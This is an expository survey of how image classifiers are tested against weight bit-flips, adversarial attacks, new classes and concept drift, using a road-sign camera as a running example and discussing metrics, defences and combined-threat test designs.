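Most of these tests run entirely in software. A script reads each weight as raw bits, flips some of them and writes the result back. Testing every bit soon becomes impractical, so newer tools test a sample of bits and estimate the error from it. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) describes one such tool from 2025, SFI4NN. Its developers found that pruning more of a network's weights makes it more sensitive to flips, probably because fewer spare weights remain to make up for a damaged one.

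Software can flip any bit at any rate, but the tester has to choose the fault pattern in advance. Hardware tools disturb a real device with radiation, laser light, electromagnetic pulses or rapid memory access, so the device determines the pattern. They are slower, and a result on one chip may not hold for another.

### Flips chosen by an attacker

An attacker who knows the weights can search for the most harmful bits to flip. Broadly, the search uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to estimate which weights matter most, and the number format to determine how far a flip would move each one.

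Stutz and colleagues adapted projected gradient descent to change the weights within a limit on bit flips, rather than an image within a limit on pixel changes. They assumed a white-box attacker who can flip any bit, but at most one per weight. They ran the search from 80 starting points and settings and reported the worst result.

After 160 chosen bit flips, the 8-bit network with the better rounding had 8.82% accuracy, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. A network of the same design averaged 88.72% after about 220,000 random flips.

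The accuracy measured after a search is again only an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy. A network that Stutz and colleagues had trained to tolerate faults scored 75.04% against 320 bit flips chosen by an earlier attack, but 39.24% against 320 chosen by their own search. Their threat model is harsher than most real situations, because Rowhammer can flip only certain cells and a real attacker might not be able to reach the 320 bits that the search selects.

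Levy, Benedek and Sharif (*Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models*, 2024) found a similar contrast in FP32 networks on MNIST. One random flip caused no measurable loss of accuracy, while one chosen flip removed more than 80% of it. They drew their random flips only from the most significant bits. Hong and colleagues found that flipping the top exponent bit does serious harm in nearly half of all weights, so an average loss of zero over 15 repetitions is surprising. Other studies support the contrast between random and chosen flips well, but this zero loss needs replication.

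Integer formats protect less against a chosen set of bit flips than against a single flip. Hong and colleagues found no vulnerable weights in an 8-bit MNIST network when they flipped one bit at a time. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack on an integer version of ResNet-18 in which flipping 13 of 93 million bits cut ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

### Measurements on physical memory

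Breier and colleagues compared four number formats on a real memory chip: 32-bit and 16-bit floating point, and 8-bit and 4-bit integers. They used electromagnetic fault injection, in which a coil near the chip emits a short pulse that disturbs its circuits. They loaded up to 4 MB of a network's weights onto the chip, fired a single pulse and read the weights back. They then put the damaged weights into the network and ran it on a separate graphics processor. They repeated this for each part of four ImageNet classifiers and tested the resulting 352 damaged networks on 4,096 images.

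One pulse changed between 6.0% and 7.5% of the bits on average, depending on the format. The table gives the resulting accuracy for two of the networks. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

| Network and format | No fault | Pulse hits first part | Pulse hits middle part | Pulse hits last part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, FP32 | 68.31% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, FP16 | 68.34% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
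| VGG-11, INT8 | 68.19% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, INT4 | 68.16% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |
| ResNet-50, INT8 | 75.24% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
| ResNet-50, INT4 | 74.68% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% |

In FP32, about 1.3% of the weights in each damaged piece became NaN ("not a number"), and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. Others grew to around 10^38. Integer weights stayed within their normal range, which explains much of their advantage.

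The damage also depends on the size of the network and its layers. Breier and colleagues emphasise that VGG-11 kept about 70% accuracy in INT8, but it did so only when the pulse hit the middle of the network. One layer there takes up about 98 MB, so they estimate that a pulse changed only 0.6% of its weights. The early layers are so small that one pulse can cover them completely, and every network in the table failed when the pulse hit them. In a 2025 experiment that they cite, pulses aimed at stored 8-bit weights also did more damage to small CIFAR-10 networks, which lost up to 40% accuracy, than to larger ones.

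The pulse overwrote whole rows of memory with the same value instead of flipping bits independently at random, and the pattern recurred over several days and after the chip had been switched off and on. A software test that flips random bits at a 6% error rate would therefore not reproduce these faults. The memory chip also had no error correction, and the network ran on different hardware, so the results are more useful for comparing number formats than for predicting how a complete camera would behave.

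In Lin and colleagues' Rowhammer attack on graphics-processor memory, by contrast, severe damage took very few flips. The attack caused eight flips, a negligible bit error rate for a chip with many gigabytes of memory. A tester who flipped random bits at that rate would almost always miss the single flip that can ruin a classifier.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each block of data, which is typically 64 bits long. The most common kind repairs one flipped bit per block and detects two.

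Memory that can correct one flipped bit in each 64-bit block works very well against rare, independent faults. For example, at a bit error rate of one in a million, VGG16 with 8-bit weights would have about 1,100 flipped bits without correction. The weights fill about 17 million blocks, and each block has about a two in a billion chance of containing two or more errors. The chance that any block has errors the memory can't repair is therefore about 3.5%, ignoring flips in the check bits.

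Single-bit correction cannot repair a block with two or more errors. At a high error rate of 1%, Stutz and colleagues calculate that 13.5% of blocks have that many. An attacker may also aim several flips at one block, and a pulse that overwrites whole rows would cause more errors than the correction can repair. A test with random single flips covers neither case.

Check bits also take up space. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh describe codes that store them in bit positions that small weights leave unused. One code repairs one error per 64 bits and another repairs two, but the device still has to decode every block.

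### Detecting and repairing faults

Another approach, which uses fewer resources, is to detect changed weights and reload them. RADAR, one of the detectors that Breier and colleagues review, stores a two-bit checksum for each group of weights and checks it while the network runs. On ResNet-18, it detected 96.1% of faults and added about 1% more computation and 5.6 KB of memory.

BARE-AI, proposed by Rahaman and colleagues, monitors the network's behaviour instead of its weights. Counters in the processor record statistics for each layer's outputs, such as how many are zero and how widely they vary. A small classifier then classifies the pattern as normal or abnormal. If it is abnormal, the system identifies the layers that have changed most and moves their unusual weights towards values typical of the layer.

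Rahaman and colleagues report detection rates of up to 98% on vision models and recovery to nearly the original accuracy. They estimate from a circuit design that the method adds less than 3% to energy use and about 10% to running time. All of these figures come from the method's developers.

Layer outputs depend on the images as well as the weights. Snow on the signs or a new sign such as R-118 could change the same statistics without any fault in memory. Tests of such a detector for the sign camera should therefore measure false alarms on unfamiliar images as well as missed faults on familiar ones.

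### Hardened training

Another option is to make the network itself less sensitive to flips. The method with the clearest explanation is weight clipping, in which Stutz and colleagues kept every weight within a narrow range during training, such as −0.1 to 0.1. Training still rewards high scores for the correct labels, and a network with small weights can only produce them by using more of its weights, so each flip affects a smaller part of the total. Merely scaling down all the weights would not help, because the errors from flips would shrink in the same proportion.

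They tested this explanation by training a clipped network to be less confident, so that it no longer needed such high scores. At a 1% error rate, its accuracy was 70.60%, compared with 86.92% for the clipped network trained normally.

Training then also included random bit flips. The network processed each batch once with clean weights and once with freshly flipped ones, and the update combined the two gradients. At a 1% bit error rate, the best version kept 93.64% accuracy, compared with 67.95% for a network trained with neither clipping nor flips. Without faults, the best version's accuracy was 95.38%, 0.3 points lower than that network's.

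Hardening networks against random bit flips also gave them limited protection against flips chosen by an attacker. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of four 8-bit networks under the most damaging attack that Stutz and colleagues found.

| Training | No flips | 160 chosen flips | 320 chosen flips | 640 chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 95.11% | 8.82% | 8.82% | 8.82% |
| Clipping | 94.66% | 79.52% | 39.24% | 16.07% |
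| Clipping and random flips | 94.58% | 85.34% | 66.14% | 19.64% |
| Clipping and chosen flips | 94.46% | 84.80% | 73.78% | 22.57% |

The network in the third row trained with about 880,000 random flips at a time, yet 640 chosen flips ruined its accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, training with random flips stopped helping at a smaller number of chosen flips. No version kept more than 4% accuracy under 240 chosen flips, and the training lowered fault-free accuracy from 63.23% to 57.70%.

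These networks used integer weights. Floating-point networks are harder to protect because a single flip can change a weight by so much. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (Pranto, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains networks so that the loss changes less sharply when the weights change. On a small FP32 network for MNIST, this reduced the share of weights in which a single flip can do serious harm from 48.3% to 38.8%, with almost no effect on clean accuracy. The network still had 8,482 such weights.

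Two simpler methods need no retraining. One, tested by Hong and colleagues, caps each layer's outputs at the highest value recorded on ordinary images. It cut the share of vulnerable weights in AlexNet, an older ImageNet network, from 47% to 5% without any loss of clean accuracy. In VGG16, 12% of weights remained vulnerable.

Fuengfusin and Tamukoh multiply each layer's weights by a constant before storing them and divide by it after reading them back, which also divides the error from a bit flip. At a bit error rate of one in 10,000, an 8-bit ResNet-50 averaged 68.80% accuracy when they scaled the largest weight in each layer to 1.97, and 14.38% when they scaled it to 1.0. For floating-point weights, they assumed that something else protects the top exponent bit, so their tests leave out the most harmful flips. At the rate of one in 1,000 that they used for FP32, an unprotected ResNet-50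 would have about 25,600 flips in that bit across its weights.

Faults can also occur in the memory that holds the image and the network's intermediate results. Stutz and colleagues found that networks hardened only against weight faults remained sensitive to these faults. Flipping 0.5% of the bits in the input images cut the accuracy of one such network to 77.6%, although its accuracy was 93.64% when 1% of its weight bits flipped. Training against faults in the weights, images and intermediate results raised accuracy under the image faults to 86.2%, but also raised the error rate without faults from 4.62% to 9.16%.

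## Testing with new classes and concept drift

When a new class appears or concept drift changes the correct label for an input, the tester has to update the labels used to score the classifier. The tester can keep the original labels for adversarial attacks and weight faults, because a sticker on a stop sign or a flipped bit in the weights doesn't change the correct label.

Robustness scores are poorly suited to new classes and concept drift. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) describes a score that divides accuracy under threat by clean accuracy, so a classifier that drops from 95% to 76% scores 0.8. But for a new class, such as Spain's R-118 sign, the classifier has no earlier accuracy to divide by. Tests with attacks and bit flips also mostly measure how much accuracy the classifier keeps. To measure how well it adapts, the tester has to let it learn during the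 test.

### Rejecting images of unknown classes

Before anyone has labelled pictures of R-118, the best the camera can do is answer "unknown". The simplest method uses the network's own scores. A function called softmax converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the program returns the top label only if its number reaches a threshold θ. Two rates describe the result:

CCR(θ) = known images with the right label and a score of at least θ ÷ all known images

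FPR(θ) = unknown images with a top score of at least θ ÷ all unknown images

CCR is the correct classification rate. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of unknown images that the program accepts and labels. Raising θ lowers both rates. When θ is zero, the program accepts every image, so the FPR is 100% and the CCR equals the clean accuracy.

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off on ImageNet photographs. The known classes in both rows of the table are types of dog, but each row uses a different set. The network is a standard ResNet-50 with a softmax threshold.

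| Unknown images | CCR with no rejection | CCR at 10% FPR | CCR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices, vehicles, food and other distant classes | 67.84% | 54.95% | 31.93% |
| Other four-legged animals | 68.27% | 44.00% | 18.87% |

The network lost more than half of its correct answers when it was restricted to accepting only one unknown image in 100. The loss was greater when the unknown classes looked more like the known ones, and new road signs usually look a lot like existing ones.

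Whether rejection is worthwhile depends on how common unknown images are. If one image in 1,000 is unknown and the operator chooses the 10% setting in the first row, then for every 1,000 images the threshold would prevent 0.9 wrong labels on unknown images and withhold about 129 correct labels. It would also withhold some wrong labels on known images, which neither rate includes.

Training can improve rejection if it includes pictures of things outside the list. In one method that Bisgin and colleagues tested, the network learns to give every known label the same low probability for such "negative" images. On the harder test set, at a 10% FPR, this raised the CCR from 33.87% to 60.60% when the test used new pictures of the same negative classes, but only from 44.00% to 47.60% when it used classes absent from training. A rejection test that reuses the negative classes from training will therefore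 greatly overstate how well the classifier is prepared for R-118.

Many papers summarise rejection with the AUROC, which is the probability that a random known image gets a higher top score than a random unknown one. It doesn't measure whether the known image gets the right label. *SmoothOperator* (2026) calls the measure flawed for this reason and adds the area under the curve of CCR against FPR and the CCR at an FPR of 5%. Bisgin and colleagues also object to the area, because the curves of some methods stop before they reach a low FPR and an operator has to choose one threshold anyway.

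Their results show how the AUROC can mislead. They applied two rejection methods to the same network, which had an extra "none of these" output. The first method, which puts a threshold on the raw scores, had an AUROC of 0.968. The second, OpenMax, adjusts the scores according to how far an image's internal features lie from those typical of each class, and had an AUROC of 0.915. But at an FPR of 0.1%, the first method's CCR was 2.31% and OpenMax's was 31.07%. At an FPR of 10%, the first method's CCR was slightly higher. The CCR at an FPR the operator can tolerate is more useful than either summary.

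### Learning a new class without losing the old ones

Once somebody has labelled pictures of R-118, the trainer can add an output to the network and train it. If the trainer uses only the new pictures, the updates overwrite weights that the old classes depend on, and accuracy on those classes can collapse, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

To test class-incremental learning, the tester divides a dataset's classes into groups, called tasks, and trains the network on one task after another. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues, 2025), for example, splits CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes and CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten. After each task, the tester measures accuracy on all the classes trained so far, without giving the network the task that each image belongs to.

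Let a(t, j) be the accuracy on task j after training on task t. If the tasks are equally large, the accuracy on all classes seen so far is

A(t) = [a(t, 1) + … + a(t, t)] ÷ t.

Over T tasks, the average incremental accuracy is

[A(1) + … + A(T)] ÷ T.

Forgetting is the drop from a task's best earlier accuracy to its final accuracy, averaged over all tasks except the last:

F = [f(1) + … + f(T − 1)] ÷ (T − 1), where f(j) = max a(k, j) − a(T, j) and k runs from j to T − 1.

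An invented example with three tasks of two classes shows how the numbers relate.

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | All classes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 95% | – | – | 95.0% |
| Task 2 | 70% | 94% | – | 82.0% |
| Task 3 | 50% | 65% | 93% | 69.3% |

The average incremental accuracy is (95.0 + 82.0 + 69.3) ÷ 3 = 82.1%. Forgetting is (45 + 29) ÷ 2 = 37 points.

Papers report different averages. *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse* (2025) uses the average incremental accuracy, whereas Ashrafee and colleagues use the accuracy after the last task. In the example, the latter is 69.3%, the camera's accuracy once the operator has added the third group of signs. The average incremental accuracy is higher because it includes the early stages, when the network has few classes to confuse.

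A low forgetting score can also be misleading, since a network that never learns the new classes has nothing to forget. *Make Domain Shift a Catastrophic Forgetting Alleviator in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) therefore includes initial accuracy, the average accuracy on each task straight after training on it. In the example, initial accuracy is 94%, so the network learns the tasks well and later forgets them.

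Conversely, the formula counts some losses that are not forgetting. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (2023) points out that accuracy on the same test images usually falls as the number of classes grows, even for a network trained on everything at once, because there are more wrong labels to choose from. The survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) uses average accuracy as its main measure partly to avoid this distortion. A tester can estimate the distortion by training a comparison network on all the classes together. If that network scored 85% on the first task's classes in the example, 10 of the 45 points lost would come from having more classes and 35 from learning in stages.

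The tester should report the sign camera's accuracy on the new class, R-118, separately, because even a valid average could hide failures on that class. If R-118 is one of 200 classes of equal size, a camera that gets every R-118 wrong loses only half a percentage point of overall accuracy.

The usual defence against forgetting is rehearsal, in which the trainer keeps a small memory of old images and mixes them into later batches. Ashrafee and colleagues built their 2025 experiments on five rehearsal methods because rehearsal had worked well before. They used memories of 500 and 5,000 images (1% and 10% of CIFAR-10's training set). In class-incremental tests, old classes normally keep their appearance and labels, so stored images stay up to date. Concept drift can change the appearance or labels of old classes, leaving stored images out of date.

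### Virtual and real drift

The probability of receiving image x with correct label y has two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x).

P(x) describes which images arrive and how often. P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right label for image x. Virtual drift, such as snow on the signs, changes only P(x). Real drift, such as the reassignment of Poland's code E-20a, changes P(y | x). Both can change together, which *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls mixture drift.

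By this definition, a new class can count as virtual drift, because the arrival of R-118 does not change the right label for any older sign. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) classifies new classes this way.

Drift also varies in speed. In abrupt drift, the change happens at one moment, as it did with the Polish codes on the day the regulation took effect. In gradual drift, old and new versions both arrive for a while, and the new one becomes more common. This happens when signs are redrawn, because road crews can't replace all the old ones overnight. In incremental drift, a single version changes slowly, as when paint fades.

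*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) simulates gradual drift by changing each example with a probability that rises linearly. If the drift starts at example d and lasts for w examples, the probability at example t is (t − d) ÷ w. With w = 2,500, an example 1,000 places after the start has a 40% chance of being changed.

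### What happens when two labels swap

The simplest test of real drift is to swap two labels. Suppose a classifier has ten classes and is 95% accurate on each. The tester takes 100 images from each class and swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" in the answer key.

The classifier still correctly labels 760 of the 800 images in the other eight classes. It used to label 190 of the 200 cats and dogs correctly, and all 190 of those answers are now wrong. Of its ten errors on cats and dogs, any that confused one with the other are now right. If its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about one of the ten becomes correct. The accuracy is therefore (760 + 1) ÷ 1,000, or about 76%.

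The images and weights haven't changed, so resistance to noise, stickers or bit flips doesn't help. A perfect classifier's accuracy would fall from 100% to 80%, a slightly bigger drop than the 95% classifier's.

"Label swap" sometimes means a one-way change. In the version by Cerqueira and colleagues, examples of one class take the label of a second class, which keeps its own label. With the ten-class classifier above, that would reduce accuracy to about 86%, compared with 76% for an exchange. A recovery time after a "label swap" is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which version the tester used.

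### Test-then-train evaluation

A fixed test set can measure the drop to 76%, but measuring the recovery requires a stream of new examples. In test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation, the tester repeats four steps:

1. Give the classifier the next image, or the next batch.
2. Record its answer before revealing the label.
3. Reveal the correct label and score the answer.
4. Train the classifier on the image and its label.

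The tester scores the classifier on each image before training it on that image, so memorizing the image can't raise the score. A tester who works in batches also records the number of recovery steps.

The score should cover only recent images. Suppose the classifier labels 10,000 images at 95% accuracy before the swap and 500 at 76% after it. Its accuracy over the whole stream is still 94.1%, so the drop would be hard to notice.

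Step 3 is unrealistic for many systems. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that their tests assume immediate labels, which are often unavailable in practice. A sign camera, for example, doesn't receive the correct code right after it reads a sign. A person may check a sample and provide labels weeks later, or the labels may never arrive.

### Detection delay and false alarms

If labels do arrive, the simplest drift detector counts the errors in each block of labelled images and raises an alarm when there are too many. With the swap above, the error rate jumps from 5% to 24%.

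| Block size | Errors that trigger the alarm | Chance of detecting the swap in the first full block | Average gap between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 images | 4 or more | 74% | About 1,300 images |
| 100 images | 12 or more | Over 99% | About 23,000 images |

The short block allows a quicker alarm but triggers many more false ones. These figures follow from the binomial distribution and assume that errors are independent. On a real road they aren't, because one dirty lens or foggy morning can spoil many images in a row. A false alarm may lead the operator to retrain a classifier that was working properly, and an attacker may try to trigger one.

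To compare detectors fairly, Cerqueira and colleagues count an alarm as correct if it comes between the start of a drift and a fixed number of examples after its end. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of drifts detected, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean. They measure delay from the start of the drift and divide it by the number of examples allowed after the drift ends. The result stays within their stated range of 0 to 1 only for abrupt drift. In their gradual tests, the drift itself lasts for that same number of examples, so an alarm at the deadline would score 2.

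They tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. In each of 50 trials per setting, they shuffled the data to remove any existing drift and introduced new drift at a random point. This let them use real data while knowing when the drift began. The table gives average F1 scores for abrupt drift.

| Detector | What it monitors | Input features rearranged | One class relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD(X) | Inputs only | 0.98 | 0.00 |
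| SEED | The classifier's errors | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | The classifier's errors | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| GMA | The classifier's errors | 0.13 | 0.15 |

ABCD(X) detected changes in the inputs almost perfectly but was useless when only the labels changed. A better design couldn't fix this, because relabelling doesn't change P(x) and the detector receives only the inputs. For example, monitoring only a camera's images might detect snow, but not that E-20a has moved.

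GMA's recall (the share of drifts it detected) was 0.97 or higher in every setting, but between 92% and 95% of its alarms were false. A test that reported only recall would rank it near the top.

Gradual drift was generally harder to detect than abrupt drift. For rearranged features, ABCD(X)'s recall fell from 0.96 to 0.76. Even for abrupt relabelling, the best F1 score was only 0.37, although the change happened at a single known moment and every label was available. The data were tables of numbers, such as sensor readings and electricity prices, and the classifier was a small decision tree that kept learning throughout, so image classifiers might produce clearer or weaker signals. The shuffling also removed seasons and other patterns over time, which are common causes of false alarms in real use.

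### Do swapped labels resemble natural drift?

Swapping labels is convenient because the tester controls the size and timing of the change. But the network can still tell cats from dogs, so an operator who learned of a pure swap could restore 95% accuracy without any training by exchanging the two names in the program's list of labels. The test therefore measures how fast a training procedure learns a change that a person could enter by hand.

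Ashrafee and colleagues criticise earlier work that treated drift only as a change of labels, because in many real streams the labels stay the same and the images change. The objection is fair where the threat is snow, new cameras or redrawn signs. Relearning may also be harder in those cases, since the network might need new internal features, whereas after a label swap it only has to connect existing features to different outputs. But official codes do change, so tests of real drift are still necessary. A swap only approximates such changes, because codes can be reassigned in a chain, as when Poland moved the junction board to E-20 and gave E-20a to a different sign.

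The best evidence on natural drift comes from dated images. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) presents five time-stamped datasets, two of which contain images. Yearbook has more than 33,000 portraits of American high-school students from 1930 to 2013, and the classifier labels each student male or female. FMoW-Time has satellite photographs from 2002 to 2017 in 62 categories of land use. In the main test, a network trains on the earlier years and labels images from the later ones.

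| Dataset | Training years | Test years | New images from the training years | Later images, average | Later images, worst period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Before 1970 | After 1970 | 97.99% | 79.50% | 63.09% |
| FMoW-Time | 2002–2015 | 2016–2017 | 58.07% | 54.07% | 46.00% |

The Yearbook average varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of about six points. Accuracy didn't decline steadily with time. Networks tended to do better on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s, so a classifier's age is a poor guide to how much accuracy it has lost to drift.

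Yao and colleagues compared 13 training methods and found none that was consistently better than ordinary training on all the earlier images. Training on each period in turn raised the Yearbook average slightly to 81.98% but cut FMoW-Time from 54.07% to 44.25%. They also describe a stream version of the test, in which the tester updates the network at each time step and measures its accuracy on the next few steps. This is closer to how an operator would maintain a camera with yearly updates.

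CLEAR is a larger collection of dated images. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) sorts internet photographs from 2004 to 2014 by time stamp to replace the abrupt changes in most tests with gradual ones. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) uses CLEAR's 100-class version as ten yearly tasks of about 109,000 images each. *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning* (2022) adds another collection from the same years, in which the classifier has to identify which of 712 parts of the world a photograph was taken in.

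In all of these collections, the images change over time much more than the labelling rule does, so they mainly test virtual drift. A tester who wants to cover both kinds of drift needs dated images and changed labels. The tester should also check what data the network was pre-trained on. A network pre-trained on recent web photographs has already learned from images of later years, even if the tester then trains it only on images from 2004.

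### Adapting during use

How a classifier can adapt depends on whether it receives labels. Test-time adaptation adjusts a network to the images it is receiving, often without labels. Ashrafee and colleagues distinguish it from learning under drift, which has to revise stored knowledge for the long term. Test-time adaptation might help a camera classify images during a snowy week, but without labels it can't adapt the camera to a new code, just as ABCD(X) couldn't detect one without them.

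With labels, the network can relearn, and Ashrafee and colleagues tested this in combination with class addition. As new classes arrived, some old ones returned with a changed appearance, which they produced by applying a strong permutation to the images. They compared a network that did nothing about the drift, one that relearned from a full set of new labelled images, and one that used their own method, adaptive memory realignment. Their method works as follows:

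1. For each old class that returns, compare a network's uncertainty on the stored images with its uncertainty on the new ones.
2. If the two distributions differ by more than a threshold, treat the class as drifted.
3. Delete the stored images of that class and fill the space with new ones.
4. Continue the usual rehearsal training.

On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, both forms of relearning restored accuracy after one or two drifts. Memory realignment matched full relearning with far fewer labelled images. Surprisingly, drift did more damage when the memory was larger. Ashrafee and colleagues suggest that a larger memory keeps outdated images for longer, and that training on them keeps the network fitted to how the classes used to look. If they are right, a memory size chosen in an ordinary class-incremental test could work poorly on a stream that drifts.

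These methods normally fill their memory by reservoir sampling, which makes the problem worse because it gives every image seen so far the same chance of being stored. If a camera has learned from 5,000 pictures of a sign's old design and 500 of its new one, about ten in eleven of its stored pictures of that sign will show the old design.

Ashrafee and colleagues also explain the benefit of replacement mathematically. Let α be the share of a drifted class's stored images that are up to date, and let G_old and G_new be the average gradients from old and new images. The combined gradient is then

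(1 + α) G_new + (1 − α) G_old.

At α = 1 the old images no longer affect the update. This is optimal, as the paper claims, only if the old appearance never returns. But it does return when snow melts, and Poland's old signs are still valid alongside the new ones. A camera that deleted its stored pictures of the old signs could stop recognizing them while they are still on the road. The method also needs some labels, because it compares old and new images of the same class, and someone has to identify the class of the new ones.

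## Why separate scores leave the combined case open, and which test designs address it

The tests described so far disturb a classifier in one way at a time. On the road, a camera with a flipped bit in its memory can encounter a stop sign with a sticker on it, a week after learning the new class R-118. A manufacturer with only the separate scores knows very little about how the camera will perform in that situation.

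### Four test designs

Suppose a tester has a sticker attack, a pattern of bit flips and 1,000 images. The table shows four ways to combine them.

| Design | What the tester does | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Attacks the undamaged network, then runs clean images through the damaged one | The accuracy under each threat alone |
| Worst-of-several | Runs the same two tests, but counts an image as correct only if it passes both | The share of images that are safe whichever single threat occurs |
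| Simultaneous | Runs attacked images through the damaged network | The accuracy while both threats are present |
| Sequential | Applies one threat, keeps its effects on the classifier, then applies the other | How an earlier threat changes the effect of a later one |

A sequential test differs from separate tests only if the earlier threat causes a lasting change, such as damaged weights, retrained weights or outdated images in a rehearsal memory. An adversarial sticker that a classifier processed yesterday has no effect on it today if its weights don't change. To measure the lasting effect, the tester also needs a control copy of the classifier that faces only the later threat.

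Research on several attack norms often calls the worst-of-several score "union accuracy", and *RAMP* (2024) uses it as its main measure. Tramèr and Boneh also report the average over attacks, but consider union accuracy more natural for security. The average can be much higher, as with their L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, which had an average of 44.9% but a union accuracy of only 16.4% under L∞ and L1 attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found that training on the most damaging attack for each image does not necessarily give the best worst-case accuracy.

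The worst-of-several design requires the same images in every test. Attacks and bit flips can be tested this way, but images of a new class such as R-118 have no correct label in the old list, so new classes usually need a simultaneous or sequential test.

### What two separate scores imply

Suppose the classifier labels 80% of the 1,000 images correctly under the attack and 85% under the bit flips. It fails on 200 images in one test and 150 in the other. If no image is in both groups, 350 images fail at least once and 650 pass both tests. If all 150 are among the 200, then 800 pass both. The worst-of-several accuracy is therefore between 65% and 80%. For any two accuracies a and b, the limits are

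max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share correct under each threat alone ≤ min(a, b).

These are called the Fréchet bounds. If failures under the two threats were independent, the share would be 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%, but the scores alone don't justify that assumption. Adding threats widens the range. With four threats and 85% accuracy under each, the worst-of-several accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 85%.

A tester who recorded the result for each image can count the images that passed every test, which gives the exact share and makes the bounds unnecessary. Publishing these records would let others do the same.

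In one experiment, the true share was close to the upper bound. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against both L∞ changes and rotations with shifts, and it scored 89.6% against the first and 85.6% against the second. Those scores put the share of images robust to both between 75.2% and 85.6%, and the measured share was 83.8%. They concluded that most images are robust either to all the attacks or to none. But both attacks altered the image, and a bit flip that ruins one class could affect a quite different set of images from those that are easy to attack.

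### No lower limit for both threats at once

The Fréchet bounds apply to images tested under each threat alone, and neither test exposes the classifier to both threats at once. The simple classifier from earlier answers "stop sign" when its score is positive. If an image has a score of 1.0, the sticker lowers it by 0.7 and the bit flip lowers it by 0.6, the label stays the same under either threat alone, but together they lower the score to −0.3 and change the label. If every image were like this, both separate accuracies would be 100% and the simultaneous accuracy would be 0%.

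If one attacker chooses both the image change and the flips, and may leave either out, the simultaneous accuracy can't exceed the worst-of-several accuracy, because an image classified correctly under every combination must also be classified correctly under each threat alone. This limit no longer holds with random flips, because a flip might happen to weaken the attack.

Tramèr and Boneh tested mixed attacks that shared one budget, so their results are an incomplete guide to the combined case. They proved that, for a linear classifier, mixing two norms under a shared budget is no stronger than choosing the better one for each image. In the earlier example, the L∞ budget shifts the score by 0.96 and the L2 budget by 0.28, so half of each shifts it by 0.62, while both in full would shift it by 1.24. An attack on a damaged network is like the case with two full budgets, because a bit flip doesn't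 use up any of the sticker's budget. Even with a shared budget, mixing L∞ changes with rotations cut the accuracy of their MNIST network from 83.8% to 62.6%.

Attacks and weight faults can also affect each other because the network multiplies pixels by weights. If a fault changes a weight w by δ and an attack changes a pixel x by r, the product becomes

(w + δ)(x + r) = wx + wr + δx + δr.

The term δr appears only when both threats are present. Suppose a weight w is 0.50, a pixel value x is 0.40, and the attacker raises x by r = 0.03 to increase the score of a wrong label. Flipping the sign bit of the 8-bit weight changes it to −0.78, so δ is −1.28 and δr is −0.038. The attack alone would have added 0.015 to the score, but with the flip it subtracts 0.023, so an attacker who knew about the flip would darken the pixel instead.

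Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, derived a limit on how far joint changes to the image and the weights can shift the gap between two labels' scores. This limit contains the same kind of product, which later layers can magnify. They also describe a test in which projected gradient descent changes the image and the weights together at every step.

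### The interaction formula

Four accuracies are enough to check whether two losses add up. Let a00 be the clean accuracy, a10 the accuracy under the attack alone, a01 the accuracy under the bit flips alone and a11 the accuracy under both. The separate losses are a00 − a10 and a00 − a01. If they simply added up, the accuracy under both would be a10 + a01 − a00. The interaction is the difference between the measured accuracy and this prediction:

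I = a11 − a10 − a01 + a00.

With a clean accuracy of 95% and accuracies of 80% and 85% under each threat separately, the predicted combined accuracy is 70%. If the tester measures 60%, the interaction is −10 points, and the threats do more damage together than the sum of their separate losses. If the tester measures 75%, the interaction is +5 points, and they do less damage than that sum.

If neither threat corrects any of the classifier's original errors, a negative interaction shows that some images were classified correctly under each threat alone but misclassified under both. A positive interaction doesn't show that one threat protects against the other, because both may cause errors on the same images.

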